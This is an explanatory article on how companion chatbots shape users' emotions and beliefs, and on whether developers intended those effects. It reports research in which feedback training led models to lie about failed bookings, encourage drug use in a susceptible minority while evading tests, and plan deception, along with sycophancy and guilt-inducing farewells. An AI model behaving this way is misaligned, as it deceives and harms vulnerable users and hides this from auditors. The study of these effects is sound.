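# Intended and unintended influence of companion chatbots on users' feelings and beliefs

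## Companion chatbots and what makes an influence intended

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) describes such programs as holding complex conversations and maintaining a persistent relationship with the user. Two of the best known are Replika and Character.AI. Replika, which dates from 2017, gives each user a companion with a name, an avatar and a chosen role, such as friend or romantic partner. Character.AI lets people chat with millions of characters that other users have created. Replika reported over 30 million registered users by August 2024, and Character.AI over 20 million users in March 2024.

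A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on the same kind of technology as a companion, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of its input. Its maker sells it for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. It differs from a companion more in purpose and set-up than in technology. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and prompts of four open-source companions and four open-source assistants and found the same parts in both groups: long-term memory, timers that start the model while the user is away, and ways of sending the first message. The developers had configured those parts for different purposes. When a user is away for an afternoon, a companion called pulse saves a note about how the program itself spent the time, while an assistant called Sentient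 clears up duplicate and contradictory records about the user.

The replies also differ in some situations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Replika and Character.AI, and reports that all three most often gave practical support to users who asked for help. When users expressed distress, however, GPT-4.1 divided its replies between advice and questions, while Replika mostly asked follow-up questions.

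### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on what a survey counts. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) said they used chatbots at all, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, which draws on the same survey.

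Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a far larger share, 27% of adult internet users in the United States, from a survey in May 2026. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Two-thirds of this group had used one for amusement, while only 20% had turned to a chatbot for company when lonely. That 20% is roughly 5% of adult internet users, close to the 4% that Gottfried and colleagues found.

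In Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 adults, a sample that matched the census, about the past year. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. (Gallup also arrived at 33%, for companionship among 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).)

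Most of this happens on products that are not sold as companions. Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a product designed for companionship, though they do not say whether those percentages cover everyone or only people who had sought company. In the Elon survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Gottfried and colleagues' figures for use by all US adults, for any purpose, are 44% for ChatGPT and 3% for Character.AI.

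A product's label is also a poor guide to how people use it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that only 12% had first come for companionship, while 31% had come out of curiosity about the technology and 26% for entertainment. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) studied heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and found that some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with non-companion systems while getting work done. So to tell whether anyone meant a chatbot to affect its users in a certain way, a reader has to look at how its behaviour came about rather than at its label.

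### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

Several people, at different times and often in different companies, set the behaviour that a user meets in a chat window.

The developer first trains the language model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of human writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including a lovers' quarrel or a counselling session, and it already contains an outline of much of the later personality. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took the finished versions of two openly available models and located a direction in their internal activity that corresponds to the default "assistant" character. They then pushed the base versions of the same models along that direction and had them complete sentences about themselves. The base models, which had never been trained as assistants, tended to answer in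 the voice of helpful types of people. The researchers conclude that the assistant persona comes mainly from human personas in the base model, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two common forms of that later training. Instruction tuning gives the model many examples of instructions and good responses. In preference tuning, people indicate which outputs they prefer, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, a score that stands in for those preferences. In companion products, users might indicate their preference with a thumbs-up.

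The system prompt comes next. It is a set of hidden instructions, given to the model before the conversation starts, on how to behave. The company behind the app usually writes it. On a platform like Character.AI, the person who invented a character also writes a description of it, and many users add their own instructions. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality.

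Memory determines what carries over from one conversation to the next, and someone has to decide what it may include. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA, an assistant, records what users state about themselves and excludes the model's guesses. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user, which may be wrong and which the user never confirmed. Finally, there are product features around the model, such as notifications and unprompted messages. Miru's prompt tells the model that a long absence may signal coldness, and a long silence is a reason to send a light greeting. Another companion, N.E.K.O, pauses contact after the user says goodbye.

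These layers influence users together. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers, attributes the influence of companion chatbots to the combination of instant replies, retained context and adjustable personas, and argues that developers cannot remove the risks just by improving the model's next response. This combination makes it hard to trace an effect to anyone's intention. A user's sadness at losing a companion may depend on a memory feature from one team, a persona from a stranger and a warm tone from a model developer who has never heard of the app.

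### Intended influence and side effects

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard definition of alignment as formally building values or principles into an AI system so that people can count on it to act as it should, which includes following the instructions and preferences of developers and users. The paper notes that much alignment work assumes a person's preferences are stable, fixed in advance and independent of the system. Companion chatbots challenge both the definition and the assumption, because a chatbot can grant every request its user makes and, over some months, change what the user wants to request. Knowing whether a chatbot is aligned in the usual sense therefore doesn't tell us which of its effects on users anyone intended.

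An *intended influence* is an effect on users' feelings or beliefs that someone who built or configured the chatbot was trying to produce. They may want the effect for its own sake, as when a designer wants lonely users to feel better, or as a means to something else, as when a designer wants users to feel guilty about leaving so that they stay. As a rough test, an influence is intended if that person would think the design choice had failed without it.

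A *side effect* is an effect of a choice that someone made for another purpose. It is a *foreseen side effect* if the company knew of it or expected it and left it in place, and an *unforeseen side effect* if the company neither knew of it nor expected it. Suppose a company adds memory to spare users from repeating themselves, and some users come to feel that the chatbot knows them as nobody else does. At launch, that feeling may be an unforeseen side effect. It becomes a foreseen one if the company reads a few hundred messages from users in distress after a memory reset and changes nothing. If the marketing team then decides to promote the feature by making users feel uniquely known, the company has begun to aim at the effect.

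None of these terms means that an effect is good or bad. Calming an anxious person is an intended influence if the app was designed to do that. A side effect can leave someone less lonely or much worse off.

An unwanted message can be intended in one system and unintended in another, even though the user sees the same notification. Feng and colleagues compare several systems that might send one. In Miru and Sentient, program code checks certain conditions before a message goes out, so an unwelcome message means that the developers' checks missed a situation. GAIA's prompt instructs the model to stay silent if a background task starts by mistake, but no code enforces this, so an unwelcome message means that the model did not follow the instruction. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default unless the model outputs an explicit marker to stay quiet, so an unwelcome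 message may be the system working as designed.

The company, the creator of a character, and the user can each intend a companion chatbot's influence. The company may be two firms, one that trains the model and one that builds the app. One party can intend an influence that another doesn't foresee, so it's necessary to specify who intended it. For example, a creator who writes a jealous boyfriend for a romance story intends some discomfort, but the platform that hosts the character may know nothing about it.

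The user is the party people tend to forget. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions on top of general-purpose models, nine of whom regarded the result as a romantic partner. One had set her companion to wake on a schedule and act as it chose. She had once mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended, and after one of these wake-ups the program searched the school's website. She was deeply moved. She had aimed at giving the companion occasions to act, and presumably at a relationship in which it might touch her, but she had not asked for that search or for that feeling. Is the effect intended? In kind, yes; in its particulars, no. Many disputes about what a company "meant" its chatbot to do have this form, and it helps to ask at what level of detail the alleged aim sits. (The woman herself credited the choice to the companion.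 The definitions leave that possibility aside, since they concern what people aimed at.)

### One goodbye, four histories

A user types that she is going to head off now. The chatbot answers: "You're leaving already?"

The line comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), where it is an example of making a user feel guilty for leaving too soon. This is one of six tactics that appeared in 37% of the farewells the researchers tested on five companion apps. A sixth app, Flourish, which its makers built around well-being, used none of them. De Freitas and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that a designer's purpose affects how an app behaves. It shows that a companion app can work without such lines, but not that the other five companies wanted them, because Flourish may also differ from those apps in its underlying model and training.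 The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is. The line could therefore have come about in at least four ways.

A companion's prompt may tell it to sound reluctant whenever a user leaves. If someone at the company wrote that instruction so that users would feel guilty and stay, the guilt is a means of keeping them and the influence is intended. But a creator might have written it into a character description to make the character convincingly clingy, with no interest in how long sessions last, or the user might have written it because she likes to feel missed. The best evidence is the prompt's text and revision history, which show who added what and when, together with internal documents that explain why. Deleting the instruction and repeating the same farewells would show whether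 it affects the replies. Outsiders can do all this with open-source companions. Feng and colleagues' study excluded commercial systems whose implementation was not open to public inspection.

Companies commonly compare versions of a product by giving each to a random group of users. Suppose a chatbot company does this and keeps the version with the longer sessions, which also pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye. The staff intended to lengthen sessions. Whether they also intended to make users feel guilty depends on what they knew and why they released that version. If they read the conversations, saw that the pleading explained the gain and released the version for that reason, they intended the guilt, even though no employee wrote the pleas. If they noticed the pleading, disliked it and released the version for its other improvements, the guilt is a foreseen side effect. If they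 looked only at session length, it is an unforeseen one. The evidence is in the test logs, which can show which versions ran, which measure decided between them and whether anyone sampled the conversations before the release. If the logs show only that session length was the deciding measure, they prove that the company aimed at engagement but not whether it intended the guilt.

**Rater preference.** People who compare two replies to a goodbye may find "You're leaving already?" sweeter than "Goodbye, take care." If enough of them do, preference tuning raises the reward for the sweeter reply and the model produces it more often. The company wanted replies that people like, and the raters were picking the nicer of two sentences, so neither needs to have thought about a user who wants to leave. Kirk and colleagues, in the British study, note that developers typically train models for approval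 in brief, isolated interactions and then deploy them for sustained use, so raters don't experience such farewells over and over. To establish that a farewell arose this way, an investigator would want the rating data, to see which farewells won, and the written guidance for raters. If the guidance told raters to favour replies that keep the conversation going, the company's aim was something other than pleasing people.

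The chatbot may have picked up this line from human talk. Hosts say it to guests, and lovers say it to each other in novels and scripts. A base model will sometimes answer a goodbye the same way, though nobody intended any particular response to farewells. Finding the phrase in the training data would prove little, because a phrase this common is bound to be there. It would be stronger evidence if the base model, with no tuning or system prompt, produced the line about as often as the finished product does.

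Comparing versions of a model is the most general of these methods because it can separate origins that overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives a reluctant reply to 3 farewells in 100, the tuned model to 12, and the tuned model with the company's system prompt to 40. Human dialogue in the training data would then account for 3 of the 40 reluctant replies, tuning for another 9, and the system prompt for the remaining 28, so "just learned from the internet" would describe only a small part of the behaviour.

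Comparing a base model with its tuned version takes care, because a base model does not follow instructions or take turns in a conversation, so an investigator cannot give both the same chat. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows one way around this for a different behaviour, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To find out whether the tendency came from pretraining or tuning, the researchers rewrote the misleading user opinion as a bare statement of a wrong answer, which a base model can process, and gave both models the same wording. They then measured how strongly particular internal components pushed each model towards the wrong answer. Ten components near the model's input had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned one. That fits a tendency that existed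 before tuning and grew with it, but the researchers had picked those ten because they were the strongest in the tuned model, which exaggerates the increase.

Comparing versions of a chatbot cannot reveal what anyone knew. It would show that a prompt made reluctant farewells much more common, but not whether the prompt's author had asked for reluctance or only for "a warm, affectionate personality". To find that out, an investigator needs dated records of the request that led to the prompt, the complaints that reached the support desk, and the meeting where somebody read out the transcripts. The dates matter because the company's knowledge can change while the product stays the same. If a company first learns about the line from an outside audit, the line's influence was an unforeseen side effect until that day, and it becomes a foreseen one if the company understands the finding but keeps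 the line for other reasons.

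## How training creates influence that nobody planned

Preference tuning can teach a chatbot to plead with a user who is leaving. The model writes replies to a message, and a person, or a program that imitates one, scores them. Training then adjusts the model to produce replies like the high-scoring ones more often, and the process repeats with the adjusted model.

Training adjusts the model using only the scores. A reply may get a thumbs-up for solving the user's problem, flattering her or hiding a mistake she had no way to check, and the adjustment is the same in each case. If flattering replies score slightly better on average and the model sometimes writes one by chance, training will make them more common.

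Sycophancy is the best-studied result. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that raters often prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones, because agreement with a person's stated view tends to look like quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this bias grows during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. The raters' bias passes into the learned reward, and training the model to maximise that reward makes the bias stronger. Earlier evidence for this was mostly observational and did not cleanly separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

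Training on raters' choices can turn a small bias in those choices into a large one in the model. In the standard mathematical account of this training, a reply's final probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose raters compare two equally good replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and pick the agreeing one 52.5% of the time. The usual conversion from choices to rewards gives the agreeing reply a reward 0.1 higher. If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², about 7.4, and the model now agrees 88% of the time.

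### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on how far this unplanned influence can go, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model that had already been through safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Instead of real users, another copy of Llama supplied the ratings in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the fourth. Each round used the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially well or badly, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

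In the therapy setting, users described a strong temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported giving in to it. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, a ticketing tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and users marked down replies that mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether users really wanted to travel given the weather.

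In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and later rated the chatbot higher, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme. These behaviors emerged after only a few rounds of training and overrode the model's safety training.

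Most people who confide in a chatbot would presumably not reward it for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a majority who rated such replies badly and a minority who rated them well. Background text, which the model could read, described the majority as independent and the minority as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) describes a fictional former addict called Pedro. The chatbot advised him to take methamphetamine, but only when its "memory" indicated that he depended on its guidance. The model still learned to treat the two groups differently when the researchers removed the description of users as gullible,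 so other differences between the groups' profiles were enough.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Screening often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings after screening but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which screening often missed. In the therapy and political settings, screening caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn the behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

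When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included plans to deceive users for their own benefit. They do not conclude from this that the model acted with intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply. Nobody who built the system was aiming for the effect on the 2% of users, beyond choosing ratings as the target and, in this experiment, wanting to see what would happen.

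The experiment's biggest limitation is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also call the advice setting unrealistic, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The same behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. The experiment shows that ratings of this kind can teach a model to single people out, but not how many real users give such ratings. Running it on real people in these settings would raise ethical problems.

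Research with people fills part of the gap. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It separates how often a model uses manipulative techniques from how well they work. Simulated users can't show how well the techniques work on people, because how persuadable they are depends on their prompts. But these experiments don't train a model on the participants' ratings, so they don't replicate the 2% result.

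### Why targeting pays, and why tests miss it

Invented numbers show why such a small minority is worth a model's while. Suppose honest answers earn an average rating of 0.8 from most users and 0.5 from a susceptible 2%. Answers that encourage a harmful plan earn 0.3 from most users and 0.9 from the susceptible ones. The average reward for each way of behaving is then:

- **Always honest:** 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.794
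- **Always encouraging:** 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.312
- **Honest with most, encouraging with the susceptible:** 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

A model that encourages only certain users is rated 0.008 higher than an honest one, or about 1%. On a company's dashboard, that would look like a modest improvement in user satisfaction. The company might still expect ratings to keep the model honest, because a model that encourages everyone is rated very poorly.

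Targeting susceptible users produces a net gain only if the model can distinguish them from ordinary users. The model loses 0.5 for each ordinary user it wrongly encourages and gains 0.4 for each susceptible user it correctly encourages. Even a model that recognised every susceptible user would have a net loss from targeting if it also mistook more than about 1.6% of ordinary users for susceptible ones. A single anonymous question will rarely allow that accuracy, but months of stored conversation might. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on individual preferences, but acknowledges the danger that a model could use what it has learned about a user's emotional vulnerabilities to change what the user does.

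A test can easily miss behaviour this rare. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who draws n user profiles at random will miss all of them with probability 0.98ⁿ. The auditor therefore needs about 149 profiles for a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible user. If only one user in a thousand is susceptible, the auditor needs about 2,995. Even when the sample includes a susceptible user, the auditor has to raise the right subject with that user and recognise that one bad reply among so many is part of a pattern.

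That arithmetic also assumes that the auditor has realistic user profiles to draw from. Benchmark questions typically include no history of the person asking, and without it, more questions won't help. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no change, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of simulated users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. They conclude that a check has to use the kind of conversations the model was trained on, which usually only the company has. Carroll told The Washington Post, "No one other than the companies would be able to detect the harmful conversations."

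### ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

User ratings contributed to a product failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

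OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' memory settings sometimes made the problem worse, though it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

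OpenAI's explanation, which the company calls an early assessment, is consistent with the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It also involves another reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check until thumbs-up data helped to weaken its effect. If OpenAI is right, this counts against the stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences and not a fixable bug. More ratings of the same kind may not remove sycophancy, but a different signal can apparently limit it.

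Before release, automated tests of the update showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

In the sense used for the farewell example, OpenAI intended to produce replies that users liked, and the sycophancy was a side effect. It is less clear whether OpenAI foresaw it. By the company's account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but did not recognise it in this version before launch. Companion apps that openly optimise for engagement are different, because they aim to keep people in the conversation.

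The update was also easy to spot because it changed ordinary conversations across the product. A model that encouraged only a small minority of users could have passed the same trials and stayed in use. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 2% would have been 10 million people.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps only to the extent that users can eventually tell how a chatbot has affected them, and someone who has come to depend on one may be very satisfied with it.

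### Training for warmth reduces accuracy

Influence can also come from training that uses no ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. The models ranged from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The rewriting instructions, included in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping all facts exactly the same.

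The warm models nevertheless got more wrong. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

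What else the user said made a difference. If the message also expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. If the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, it was 11 points, and overall the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. So the loss of accuracy was greatest when a user sounded sad, as people who turn to a companion for comfort often do. (The study tested the models' answers and not whether anyone came to believe them.)

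Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these versions did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A company relying on standard tests would have seen little wrong, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, except for a drop in the smallest model, scored about as well on knowledge and mathematics.

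The researchers had expected the loss. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warm language and a reluctance to contradict tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Training a model to be warm may therefore also make it reluctant to contradict. The rewriting instructions may have contributed too, since validating a person's feelings is close to validating what she says, and the cold versions lacked this validation as well as the warmth. On either explanation, the errors were a side effect, because the instructions explicitly required the facts to stay the same. A developer who makes a companion friendlier without having read such research would probably not foresee them. Ibrahim and colleagues report that a similar trade-off can appear without retraining when a model is told to be warmer, which a companion app can do in its system prompt.

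### Emotional mirroring in companion chats

In real companion conversations, the emotions that chatbots expressed tended to follow the users'. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A program scored each message for eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. For every extra point of joy in a user's message, the chatbot's reply contained 0.33 points more joy. The increase was 0.31 for love, 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. The chatbots also expressed less anger and disgust than the users, and more joy and optimism.

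Chu and colleagues describe this as mirroring and amplifying users' emotions. The evidence is good for mirroring but weaker for amplification. After a user's message showed a strong emotion, the reply contained more of that emotion than the chatbots' average reply, but this doesn't show that the reply was more emotional than the user's message. Figures such as 0.33 and 0.11 suggest that the chatbots only partly mirrored users' emotions, although errors in the scoring program would also lower these figures.

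The chatbots also often went along with harmful content. They played along roughly 60–70% of the time when users introduced violent or sexual material, and about 45% of the time with harassment. They refused or deflected in fewer than 10% of these cases. When users brought up self-harm, the chatbots politely refused slightly more often, about 12% of the time, and another 27% of their replies were incoherent or failed to answer. These percentages are rough, because the program that sorted the replies matched human judges only 61% of the time. People also tend to post their strangest conversations, and the typical screenshot held only five messages, so the percentages don't measure how often such exchanges happen in private.

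According to Chu and colleagues, emotional entanglement is an "inevitable byproduct" of training models on human preferences. Their data can't establish this, because they did not compare any model before and after such training. A model that had only learned to continue human dialogue would probably mirror emotions too, since people often do so with each other. Whether entanglement is inevitable depends on whether models trained in different ways behave differently.

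### Measuring companionship behaviour with INTIMA

A benchmark lets researchers compare models by giving them the same messages. To build *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) identified 31 user behaviours from 53 detailed Reddit posts about relationships with AI. These behaviours include naming the chatbot, falling in love with it and preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages to match each behaviour, and 368 remained after the researchers removed four poor ones. A fourth model, Qwen-3, checks the replies for four traits that reinforce companionship (flattery or agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people) and four that maintain boundaries, such as pointing the user towards friends or professionals.

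The models tested were general-purpose ones, and most of their replies encouraged companionship. The *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* gives the percentage of replies that did so, by type of message:

| Model | Average | User describes the assistant's traits | Relationship and intimacy | Emotional investment | User vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 95.2 | 97.9 | 91.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
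| o4-mini | 80.8 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.5 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 75.9 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 91.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.6 | 88.1 | 84.9 | 71.7 | 53.6 |
| Phi-4 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 48.3 | 35.7 |

Presenting their 2026 version, Kaffee and colleagues name as the key finding that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable. The leaderboard gives a more mixed picture. Claude Sonnet encouraged companionship most often when users disclosed personal struggles, but Phi-4 and o3-mini did so least often in exactly that category. (The two measures are not opposites, since one reply can encourage companionship and set a boundary.)

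The 2026 version also says that GPT-5-mini has stronger boundaries than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini, and that users complained it was "colder". However, the two models' average scores on the leaderboard are almost the same, and GPT-5-mini encouraged companionship more often with vulnerable users. The complaint still matters for training, because if users rate a model lower for setting boundaries, a company that trains on their ratings will tend to train the boundaries away.

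INTIMA tests one message at a time, so it leaves out the history that a companion accumulates. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models equally personal messages after different conversations and scored the replies with INTIMA and two other benchmarks. The replies could differ, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. The difference depended on how much deeply personal material had built up, not on the order of the disclosures or on a single vulnerable moment. It also tended to last for several turns after the user returned to small talk. A user's profile may matter less than this history. *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (Van der Velden, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, put one-line descriptions of users before INTIMA messages and found that GPT-5.4-mini's replies hardly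 changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies did change when the user reported distress at being offline, but the thesis contradicts itself on the direction of the change.

The best evidence on whether training makes the difference comes from a longer test in *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026). A language model played four invented adults who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. The researchers scored eight models from 0, for maintaining boundaries, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. The average scores across all conversations, including a comparison group without growing attachment, were 0.14 and 0.26 for Anthropic's two models, 0.39 and 0.40 for OpenAI's, 0.80 and 0.82 for Google's, and 0.82 and 0.99 for xAI's.

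The size of these gaps depends on which model scores the replies. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which also played the users. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but with its scores the ratio between the highest and lowest fell from 7.1 to 2.4. The two judges also often disagreed about whether a growing attachment had changed a particular model's behaviour.

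The ranking suggests that strong encouragement of attachment is not inevitable. Large and small models from the same company scored alike, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the companies' later training shapes the behaviour, rather than the models' size. That is plausible, but companies also choose different text for the first stage of training, and comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

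## How companies design for attachment and longer use

Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, published its method for getting people to talk to its chatbots for longer. Training on ratings can make chatbots clingy by accident, but here the company stated its aim. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of chatbots "that prioritize user engagement to enhance retention".

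### Engagement as the training target

Chai's system used two models. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, wrote the replies. The company had tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. A smaller reward model learned from millions of logged replies to predict whether a user would keep talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user answered it, and later versions required two further messages.

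For each message from a user, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score. The company could therefore alter its chatbots' behaviour without changing GPT-J, by changing what the reward model predicted.

Irvine and colleagues tried three targets on separate groups of new users and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

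| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30 (an invented figure), the best version would have kept about 13. The target that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so choosing a version by session length alone would have been a commercial mistake. Star ratings were a poor substitute for data on users' behaviour, since about 84% were the maximum four stars and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

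GPT-J is long out of date, and the paper is visibly a draft, with placeholders for some minor figures, but the method does not depend on the model. It rests on the assumption, which Irvine and colleagues state openly, that people will talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. However, a longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean that the user finds the chatbot captivating. Under the two-message rule, a chatbot's reply to a goodbye counts as a success if the user sends two more messages, whether she is curious ("Oh, what is it?") or asking to leave ("Please let me go").

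### Emotional replies to goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues chose to study goodbyes because a goodbye signals to an app exactly when a user wants to leave. They first found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the well-being app Flourish and with an experimental companion. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to respond to one.

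For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app. In each, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells", although the user was simulated. Two of the researchers classified the replies and found manipulation in response to 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

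Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 20% pressed the user with questions. Another 16% hinted at something worth staying for, such as a selfie, 13% described holding the user back, and 3% carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

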